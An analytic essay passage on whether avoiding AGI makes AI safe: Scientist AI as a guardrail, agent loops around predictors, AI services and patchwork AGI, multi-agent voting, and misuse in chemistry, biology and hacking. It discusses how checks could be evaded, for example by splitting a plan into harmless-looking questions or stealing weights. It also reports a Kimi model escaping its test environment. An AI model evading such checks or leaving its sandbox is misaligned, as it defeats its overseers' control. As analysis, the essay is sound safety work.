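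The Predictor could then serve as a check on agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. Before it can do so, the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are, and other, partly independent controls also check the proposal. In the 2026 design, the system blocks the action if it looks riskier than doing nothing by more than a set margin. The system can also use this test to withhold the Predictor's own answers.

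The 2026 paper proves a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would be too likely to cause a specified serious harm even with the check in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors were sorted, before any training, into groups whose members do about equally well on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

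Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious plot would require many false verdicts of "safe" that fit together, which a network would hardly ever produce by accident. C should be small because training never rewards such a plot. This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in systems trained to please people. But the proof is reassuring only to the extent that C and R are small, and the paper argues that they are without measuring them in a working system. The proof also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build on the Predictor. The paper lists requirements for rewriting the data but doesn't supply a finished method.

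Scientist AI was still unfinished in late 2026. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with $40 million to build it, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which still described the system as under construction in November 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test its own assumptions. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. The group has published experiments on existing language models, including one in which the models could detect that researchers had disturbed their internal activity, but these experiments don't test the new design. On its research page in late November, LawZero still described the guardrail as something it expects Scientist AI to provide.

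### A short program around the predictor

Even if Scientist AI worked perfectly, somebody could turn it into an agent. A user could write a program that lists a hundred possible actions, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the user's goal, takes the most promising one, and repeats the process with whatever happened next. This would restore the "execute" step that Karnofsky's tool leaves out. The Predictor would still answer every question honestly and have no goal of its own, but together with the program it would form an agent with the Predictor's intelligence.

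Bengio and colleagues raised this problem in 2025 and noted that a user might cause it inadvertently. They propose having a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and refuse any that look too dangerous. That could work well while the developer runs the system, because users would only get answers that had passed the check. It would not stop a thief who copied the weights and left out the check. It might also miss a plan that a user had split into many harmless-looking questions, though a good predictor might detect where the questions were leading. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough, and also call for laws and international treaties.

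The design still has an advantage if hidden goals are the main danger, because an agent with a goal somebody wrote down and a planner that reports risks honestly is better than one whose goals nobody knows. LawZero is working on agents that would use the Predictor. But such an agent could be an AGI, so this approach might make AGI safer without avoiding building it.

### Model, product or rules

Whether an AI is a tool depends mostly on the product built around the model. The same language model can run a question-and-answer website or a coding agent. Karnofsky's definition implies this, because the instruction to summarise or execute comes after the reasoning step.

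How much somebody could gain by changing the product still depends on the model. If a programmer put a loop around AlphaFold, it would predict more protein structures but be no closer to running a company. A loop around a model that can plan, write code and predict how people will react might produce something close to AGI. Training can affect how honest the resulting agent is, as Bengio hopes, but no known training method prevents people from using a general planner to plan.

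Rules determine whether an AI tool stays a tool after the developer sells it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can limit what customers connect to it and look for signs that they have built an agent. Once the weights are public, it can do neither. The developer may also want to turn the tool into an agent itself, since many customers will pay for agents, so somebody else would have to enforce the rules.

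Premise 3 is therefore a fairly safe assumption for narrow tools. For general-purpose tools that approach expert level, it is probably false unless rules prevent people from making them autonomous, because doing so takes little work and many people have a reason to do it. The rules would also have to get stricter as the tools improved, since running a better model in a loop produces a more capable agent.

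## General capability built from limited parts

Premise 3 also requires that the limited systems people build do not add up to an AGI. A company can do things that none of its employees can do alone, and a group of AI systems might be similar. If so, inspectors who checked each system separately could find no AGI even though the group as a whole was one.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) expects general ability to come from many systems working together, which he calls "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text. Some services coordinate others. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers combines separate parts for vision, planning, recognising speech and working out what the speaker meant. Drexler thinks engineers could keep combining parts in this way until AI services covered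 every task.

The most important service is the one that develops new services. Suppose a city wants to predict which of its water pipes will burst, and no existing system can do it. Development services would interpret the request, clarify it with the city, suggest designs, build and test a system, then monitor and upgrade it. The city would get its system without anyone needing to own a single AI that could learn any job.

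Drexler describes stable systems that build other stable systems, instead of the AGI that rewrites itself in the traditional picture of an intelligence explosion. People can test each system before using it. Progress might still be very fast, because AI would do more and more of the research that improves AI. Drexler sees little reason to build an AGI agent as well, since the services could already do anything useful that it could.

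This seems to help the "don't build AGI" argument, because it offers the benefits of AGI without a single powerful agent. However, Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS is "effectively equivalent" to the "G" in AGI. If AGI means AI that can do all the tasks people can, a complete set of services would be an AGI, though it might lack a single set of long-term goals directing everything.

Drexler says there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents", and warns that connected services might begin to act like an agent without anyone intending it. Services that could build any kind of AI could also build a dangerous agent. He expects somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevent it, so his model still depends on premise 5, that the refusal to build AGI lasts.

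He does think services would give people more ways to stay safe. Different developers could supply competing systems, and some systems could look for flaws in what others propose. It would be harder to get independent criticism from the parts of a single AGI.

### The case for one unified agent

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks unified agents would eventually outcompete combinations of services. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, agrees that services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before one system can do all those jobs. But he argues that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, and that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

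Many tasks are also hard to divide. To write his criticism, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he kept revising that impression as he wrote. It isn't clear how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Ngo accepts that an AGI might contain separate modules, as a brain has lobes. But he expects training to find a better division of labour than people could design, even if nobody can understand what each module does.

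A unified agent could also avoid a lot of duplication. A lawyer and an engineer both need to read, remember and plan. If a thousand services need those same abilities, it may be cheaper to build them once. A system with them could also learn a new job quickly, as people do, without anyone training a new service.

Developments since 2019 largely support Ngo on this point. Developers now use the same language models for translation, programming and medical questions, whereas Drexler's picture suggests a different system for each. But companies still sell many of these models as services for limited tasks, so Drexler was partly right about how people would use AI.

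Ngo also worries about the system that coordinates the services. Combining services to do an unfamiliar task requires a broad understanding of the world and may require planning far ahead, so a coordinator is harder to limit than a translation program. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Developers could try to build the coordinator from limited services too, but that design might not work as well as a unified one.

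Competition may also remove the people who direct the services. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. The company might replace the executive and give the AI the open-ended goal of maximising shareholder value. Drexler thinks companies face little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are high and leaders usually have time to evaluate advice. His argument is reassuring only if leaders remain able to evaluate that advice.

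Even so, Ngo thinks a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. He mainly doubts that people would stop at services.

### Patchwork AGI

Drexler's services are developed deliberately. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers how AGI could appear without anyone planning it. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task people routinely do, and suggests that it may first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that have this ability together although none has it alone.

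The network would work by delegation. An agent that lacked a skill would pass the task to one that had it, or break the task into pieces for several others. In the paper's example, the task is to write a financial analysis report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures from the filings, such as revenue and net income.
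3. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures.
4. Agent A combines the results into a report.

By late 2026 a single leading agent could probably do all of this, so the example of financial reports explains how delegation works but no longer shows why anyone would need it.

Agents from different companies also need a common way to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol lets AI systems connect to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange messages and tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult and expensive, but it could grow faster than the safeguards if connecting them becomes almost free.

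They also give an economic reason to expect many agents instead of one. The most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This argument is about the cost of using a highly capable system for simple work, while Ngo's efficiency argument is about the cost of building the same abilities many times. Both could be right, since a company might use cheap specialists for routine tasks and one expensive general model to coordinate them.

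A network of agents could become a patchwork AGI gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator if agents could find and hire one another. If agents set the objectives and hired people only for physical work or narrow expertise, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

Testing each agent separately would not reveal what they could do together. Agents B, C and D might all fail a test of financial analysis, because the ability would exist only once they were connected. There might also be no release date and no developer responsible for the whole network, because it could change each time somebody added an agent.

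Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose watching groups of agents for several signs:

- Groups regularly solve problems that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general.
- The most capable groups manage increasingly complex tasks.
- New combinations of agents often produce new kinds of ability.
- Stable clusters form in the network and exchange large amounts of information.

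These are sensible signs to look for, but someone would need to see what agents were doing across many companies to spot them. They also do not provide a clear threshold, and the paper acknowledges that patchwork AGI may emerge gradually.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves, which a test of a single agent would not have revealed. But they ran on highly capable general-purpose models, so the attack did not show that weak agents with different skills can together become an AGI.

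The paper expects a patchwork partly because most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours or more. That reason is now out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still do worse than people on work that depends on judgement.

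AI agents may perform much worse in real jobs than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimated task length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Still, three hours is no longer a good description of what the best agents can do. Better agents need less help with long tasks, but any network they form will also be more capable.

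### A million steps without a mistake

Combining AI systems can make them more reliable even without giving them new skills. Suppose a model gets each step of a job right 99.9 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance that it completes a 1,000-step job is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent.

Now suppose it makes three independent tries at every step and takes the majority answer. A step goes wrong only if at least two tries fail, which has probability

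3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

The chance of completing all 1,000 steps is then about 99.7 per cent. The model is no more intelligent than before, but the job takes three times as many tries.

For a million steps, the same majority vote would succeed only about 5 per cent of the time, so a task that long would need more votes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can work in practice. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six discs, after which their success rate fell to zero.

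Meyerson and colleagues made every move a separate task. Their system, MAKER, gives a model the positions of the discs, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. The model returns only the next move and the new positions. MAKER repeats the query until one answer is three votes ahead of every other answer. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because these are often signs of faulty reasoning. With GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small OpenAI model, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

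If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to choose from, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, which gives a million-step job about a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer job does not need many more votes per step.

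This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent. But copies of the same model learned from the same data and may make the same mistakes. Suppose the model still gets one step in a thousand wrong, but a tenth of its errors are on steps that it gets wrong every time. Voting cannot fix those errors, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps cannot rise above 0.9999^1000, or about 90 per cent, no matter how many votes the system takes. For a million steps the chance is practically zero. If all the errors were of this kind, voting would not help, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps would still be 37 per cent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calls the remaining error rate a "shared-failure floor".

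Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and no step went wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, some steps were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Discarding those answers reduced these shared errors. For harder tasks, they suggest rewording the question or using different models so that the votes are less likely to share a mistake.

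The experiment is strong evidence that AI can complete a very long task by combining many small ones. But the researchers had already supplied the strategy and divided the puzzle into steps, and an ordinary program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi. Running a company is much harder to divide into steps, partly because people often disagree about what the next step should be. Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting agents divide up the multiplication of large numbers. The early results were promising, but this task is still far from open-ended work.

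They argue that this approach could be safer than building more intelligent models, because an agent that sees only one move has little chance to pursue a plan of its own, and independent agents would find it hard to conspire. That seems right, but the whole system could still do harm. If somebody gave it a million-step plan for a cyberattack, agents that saw only their own steps might be less likely to recognise the attack and refuse.

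### When teams of agents help

Most jobs are less orderly than the Towers of Hanoi, and adding agents can make the results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the others, the agents discussed the problem, took instructions from an orchestrator, or did both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents similar computing budgets.

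| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

Financial analysis suits a team because different agents can study news, filings and other evidence at the same time, but in the Minecraft test each action depends on the ones before it. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team had one agent handle the recipe, another check the stone and a third make the wall, and it wasted much of its budget on messages. When the agents worked separately, the success rate was only 17 per cent. Teams also did slightly worse than single agents at fixing software.

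Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that pattern holds for newer models, there will be less reason to form teams as models improve. But the figure comes from models of 2025 and earlier, and teams might help more on harder tasks.

An orchestrator can catch mistakes before they spread. Kim and colleagues estimate that separate agents multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. These numbers measure the extra work that coordination failures caused during the task. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did, which is a better guide to how much the mistakes mattered in the end.

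Teams struggle partly because agents lose information when they summarise their work for one another. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that a summary cannot contain more information about a problem than the material it came from. On questions that required several linked facts, single agents matched or beat teams when both could do the same amount of reasoning. Teams may still do better if they can use more computation, or if a single agent has trouble using the information in a long document.

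*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off. A single agent keeps all its reasoning in one place, while each member of a team has only its own work and short messages from the others. The difficulty Ngo describes in dividing up an essay is similar, because an overall impression of someone's ideas is hard to put in a short message.

Teams also do worse on average in larger comparisons. *PACE* (2026) combined 358 comparisons between teams and a single model that answered once. Teams scored about 3 points lower out of 100 and won 37 per cent of the comparisons. One study supplied half of these results, and the gap was 1 point when every study counted equally. In 360 comparisons with a single model that could produce several answers, teams scored about 5 points lower and won 24 per cent. Some apparent benefits of teamwork may therefore come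 from having more tries.

Teams of agents can also become too large. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the least text per agent when they had about eight agents. In larger teams, coordination took up a growing share of the work. This finding is about cost, and a rich company might still pay for a larger team if it could finish something valuable.

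Some theoretical results are much more favourable. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes a proof that a team's advantage over a single agent can grow without limit as a task requires more successive steps. It explains that results differ partly because researchers make different assumptions about what agents know, how they communicate and how much computation they can use.

These experiments make it unlikely that connecting lots of agents would automatically produce an AGI. But most of them compare a team with one agent on a similar budget. An inefficient patchwork AGI would still be an AGI, and somebody might pay for it if no single agent could do the job.

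### Narrow parts and narrow jobs

The experiments also don't show that narrow AIs can be combined into general AI, because the systems they tested were built from general-purpose models. GPT-4.1 mini can write an essay, although MAKER used it only to move discs. Kim and colleagues used models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving one of these models a narrow job limits what it does in that system but doesn't remove its other abilities.

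Drexler's talking car is closer to a composite of narrow AI. Its parts can do more together than separately, but engineers decided how to connect them, and the car can't do a company's accounts. To handle unfamiliar jobs, a composite needs something that can understand the request, choose the right parts and notice when their answers make no sense. A general-purpose model can do much of this, so it makes a good orchestrator, but a composite that includes one no longer has only narrow parts.

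The orchestrator might also be built from narrow parts, as Drexler's model suggests, but no one has shown that this can produce anything as general as an AGI. So the second half of premise 3 is fairly plausible if the world keeps only narrow systems. It is much less plausible if the world also keeps general-purpose models just short of AGI, because those models could coordinate the narrow systems and fill many of the gaps between them.

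### What makes a composite controllable

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre recommends composites of AI models and ordinary software. They are meant to stay "strictly controllable" because people could monitor and understand how the parts worked together. Tomašev and colleagues worry about a rather similar arrangement, in which limited parts together have general abilities. Whether such a system is a safeguard or a danger depends on how people connect the parts and what they let the whole do.

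A drug company could use a language model to suggest molecules, a protein model to predict what they bind to, and an ordinary program to check for known poisons. A chemist would review each molecule before a laboratory made it, and could stop the work at any time. The components would be unable to add new components or give themselves more access. People could plausibly control this combined system even if nobody fully understood the two models.

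A different company might give an orchestrator a budget and tell it to develop a profitable drug. The orchestrator could hire agents from other companies, order experiments and change its plan when something went wrong. Its messages might all be in plain English, but there could be too many for anyone to read. People would have much less control over this composite, even if it used the same models.

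| Feature | Easier to control | Harder to control |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Engineers choose them in advance | Agents find and hire one another |
| Planning | People approve the plan and important changes | An orchestrator changes the plan by itself |
| Messages | Few enough for people to check | Too many or too obscure to check |
| Access | People release results from a closed system | Agents can spend money and use the internet |
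| Stopping | One owner can stop every part | Many owners control different parts |

Aguirre wants a credible failure rate for any system that acts by itself, but a low failure rate for each part would not be enough. If a composite has 100 parts, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of a dangerous failure in a given year, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one will fail that year. Extra checks can reduce this risk, but a checker that uses the same model as the agent it supervises may miss the same dangers.

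A composite system can also fail when every part does its job. Suppose one agent reads a company's email and another pays its bills. Each may work correctly on its own, but if somebody connects them, a criminal could email a convincing false invoice and get it paid. Engineers would need to test the connection as well as the two agents.

The mathematical proofs Aguirre hopes for should be easier to apply to the ordinary software around an AI than to a large neural network. But even if engineers proved that this software could always disconnect every agent, people would still have to notice a problem before the agents did serious harm.

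Tomašev and colleagues propose similar protections for networks of agents. They would keep the network separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information through approved channels, and people would check their outputs before those outputs affected the real world. These protections would make a patchwork AGI much easier to control if one appeared, but they would also make the network slower and less useful, so companies would have a reason to weaken them.

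Aguirre is therefore right that a composite can be general, capable and controllable, at least if people keep making the important decisions. But, like a single tool, the composite could become much more autonomous without anyone training a new model. Someone at the drug company might only have to let the language model approve its own suggestions and order the experiments.

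## Misuse of specialised AI in biology, chemistry and hacking

People can use an AI to do great harm even if it leaves every important decision to them. Carlsmith's three conditions for an AI that might take power are advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. If a person supplies the planning and the awareness, the AI needs only the capability. Misuse is therefore a test of premise 1, that AI causes existential catastrophe only through AGI, and premise 4, that people can govern the risks of what they build instead of AGI.

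### When a person does the planning

In a thought experiment from Bostrom, an AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It realises that people might stop it and that their atoms would be useful, so it turns them into paperclips along with everything else. In a modified version, the AI is just as good at organising production, but it can't make strategic plans and doesn't understand its own situation. A person who wants power makes up for this by writing the plans, making strategic judgements when the AI needs them, hiding the work from the authorities and setting up more copies of the AI. Everyone else still dies or permanently loses any say over the future.

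The example shows that an AI doesn't need aims of its own to help cause an existential catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence that this could happen without AGI, because it assumes an AI so capable that one person could use it to overpower the rest of the world. Doing so would probably take great skill at hacking, persuasion and military strategy as well as production. An AI with all these skills would be very general, and might count as AGI under Google DeepMind's levels, though not under Aguirre's definition.

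The computer worm Stuxnet had no aims of its own, yet it sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Its makers spent years on planning and intelligence work. The worry is that AI could let a much smaller group do something similar.

Human planners have weaknesses that an autonomous AI might not. One person can direct only a limited number of systems at once, and accomplices have to exchange messages, move money and buy equipment, which the police might notice. But misuse could become dangerous earlier than loss of control, since it requires a less capable AI. Solving the alignment problem might not help much against misuse, because an AI that reliably did what its user wanted would also help a user who wanted to commit murder.

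Carlsmith's account covers this case if the person and the AI are counted together, since the pair meets all three of his conditions. But a ban on AGI would apply only to the AI.

Another objection is that misuse of specialised AI is an ordinary dual-use problem, like those in nuclear technology and biology, where people can use the same technology for good or harm. On this view, the new problem with AI is that it might pursue goals of its own. The main replies are that an advanced AI could help with many kinds of attack, that it costs almost nothing to copy, and that developers keep improving it, so this year's rules may not suit next year's model.

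The first reply is about generality, so it gives little reason to worry about a program that only predicts protein shapes. The other two also apply to narrow systems. Even if the objection were right, it would not support premise 1, since a familiar kind of danger can still be existential. It might support premise 4 if governments had a good record of controlling dual-use technology, but they have not fully stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, and cyberweapons have spread beyond state control.

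### A drug program and 40,000 toxic candidates

The best-known evidence about a truly narrow system comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs. Its software normally used toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports the results of having the software look for toxic molecules instead.

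Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons and many new substances. Fabio Urbina told the magazine that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before", because the company used the same kind of model to generate potential new drugs.

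Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, says some were predicted to be more toxic than known weapons. But it points out that the experiment showed how easily people could redirect the software and how many candidates it would find, not that any particular candidate was toxic.

Suppose, for illustration, that one prediction in a hundred was right. The list would contain 400 substances as dangerous as predicted, but an attacker would have to make and test the candidates to find them. Someone with the skill and equipment to do that could probably have copied a known chemical weapon already. So the experiment is good evidence that a narrow AI can suggest weapons, but weak evidence that it would make chemical attacks much more common or deadly.

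It also raises a problem for premise 4. A developer can't simply remove all information about toxicity from the software, because a drug company needs it to keep its medicines safe. Restricting who can use the software might work better, at least until somebody releases a similar program publicly.

### Viruses that infect bacteria

Biological design models can now propose whole genomes. A genome language model learns from genetic sequences in roughly the way a chatbot learns from text. In 2025, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* reported the first AI-designed genomes of working bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria. The version published in *Science* in August 2026, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* by King, Driscoll and colleagues, describes 16 phages that worked in the laboratory.

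The phages could infect bacteria that had become resistant to this type of virus. That could be very useful in medicine, because doctors might one day use phages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. One biologist who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch* said the researchers also took safety precautions beyond what the law required.

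The biologists disagreed about the danger. Víctor de Lorenzo noted that the same approach might produce viruses that attack helpful bacteria. He thought that if researchers extended it to viruses that infect more complex organisms, somebody might create one that targeted certain tissues or even certain groups of people. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist, considered the risk lower than with ordinary language models, because researchers have to test the designs one by one. The team had tested about 300 of the thousands of genomes the models generated, and only about 5 per cent of those tested worked. He doubted that rate would improve dramatically, since the models have limited data to learn from. He compared the approach to a Nobel Prize-winning method of making stem cells that is still inefficient 14 years after the prize.

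His argument is more reassuring about amateurs than about professionals. At a 5 per cent success rate, someone who could test only one or two designs would probably fail, but a well-equipped laboratory could test hundreds, as this one did. Later models may also have a higher success rate than the first ones that worked.

Even so, designing a virus that would cause a human pandemic is likely to be much harder. These phages have small genomes that encode just over ten proteins, and they only have to infect bacteria in a dish. *From prompts to genomes*, a paper from October 2026, argues that a model can write a plausible sequence without producing a genome that works. A virus must also copy itself, package its genetic material and suit its host. An attacker could not test safely or in secret whether a new virus would spread among people.

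The paper adds that a sequence can be very different from anything in nature and still work. Comparing such a sequence with known organisms provides less evidence of what it will do, so researchers have more need to test its behaviour and assess its safety. Novel designs may therefore be harder for both attackers and defenders to judge.

The phage experiment is more worrying than the chemical one because the researchers built the viruses that the AI designed and found that some of them worked. A virus also copies itself, so one success could do far more harm than one batch of poison. The experiment doesn't show, however, that AI can design a pandemic virus.

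Genome models are narrow by any normal definition. They can't explain laboratory work to a beginner, order equipment or work out why an experiment failed. They are therefore most useful to experts, while a general-purpose assistant might do more for a novice. Transformer argues that a motivated expert with a powerful biological model would not need AGI to develop a new bioweapon, and compares a limited but dangerous AI to a toddler with a gun. But these models provide only a design, not a finished weapon like a loaded gun, so the expert would still have to do most of the work.

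### Hacking with general-purpose models

The evidence on hacking is more recent and much more direct, but it is mostly about general-purpose AI. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The title of its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is a fair summary. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software that security teams had designed to test their own defences. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

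The NCSC did not find any new kind of weakness. Compared with human attackers, the AI agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from their failures immediately and cost little to run on a large scale. They could find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The agents were noisy, which made them fairly easy to detect, though the agency warned that later ones might be stealthier. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

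That is encouraging about defenders' abilities, but less so about whether they will use them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, had warned three weeks earlier that organisations had put up with weaknesses "for far too long". Horne also described benefits for defenders. Major technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a fix helps only the organisations that install it. David Chismon, who co-wrote the November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

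Criminals have had little need to build narrow hacking models. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* describes an earlier NCSC forecast for the period to 2027. The agency expected that only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own models for attacks, and that everyone else would use models already on the market. The attacks of 2026 fit that forecast well. The models used in the latest attacks can also do many other things, which counts against Transformer's prediction that the first AI risks to affect whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

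Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for misuse related to hacking. It concluded that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise the work, not in technical skill. This supports the idea that a person can provide the planning while a machine provides the skill. But a test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, suggests that leading models can also handle much of the planning, so people may soon have to supply less of it.

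The AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated computer network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute had reported only in April that a model had, for the first time, completed an attack on a simulated small company with weak defences.

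The institute switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with hacking, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. Anyone who stole the weights or downloaded an equally capable open model might be able to remove the safeguards.

These results provide little evidence about narrow AI. The attacks that the NCSC described are fast and cheap because they use general-purpose models, which would be unavailable if the world kept only systems such as chess programs and protein models. Most of those attacks could continue if the world banned only full AGI and kept general-purpose models.

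### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

A developer could also try to make a general-purpose model less capable of causing harm. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) links the decision to fears that more autonomous AI would greatly increase hacking. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had drawn attention in August by escaping a test environment to look for answers online.

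Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting weaknesses in software as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then used its own test of real software flaws to compare the model with a version trained with the security material and tasks included.

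| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made on its predecessor, K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). The released model still succeeded more than twice as often as K3.

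Programming and hacking overlap a great deal, which probably explains why the cuts didn't achieve more. Someone who understands how a program works can often see how it could fail. A developer could remove more of the training data, but eventually the model would become worse at programming. The drug software has a similar problem, since it can't avoid toxic molecules without information about toxicity. Removing knowledge should work better when a harmful skill has little to do with what customers want. For example, a model for writing advertisements would be almost as useful without any information about virology.

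Moonshot aimed to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, not to make K3.1 Pro harmless. It argued that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also thought open access would help defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

Both reasons have some force, but the comparison with closed models leaves out an important difference. If customers misuse a closed model, the company can add safeguards or cut off their access. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A three-month delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but the capability then stays available for good.

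### What would make misuse existential

Many kinds of misuse could be catastrophic. For misuse to cause human extinction or a permanent collapse, all of these things would have to happen:

- Somebody tries to kill almost everyone, or uses a weapon that spreads much further than they intended.
- The weapon works in the real world as well as in a computer or laboratory.
- It reaches nearly everybody, including people in remote places and people who isolate themselves.
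- Defences fail almost everywhere.
- The survivors, if there are any, never recover.

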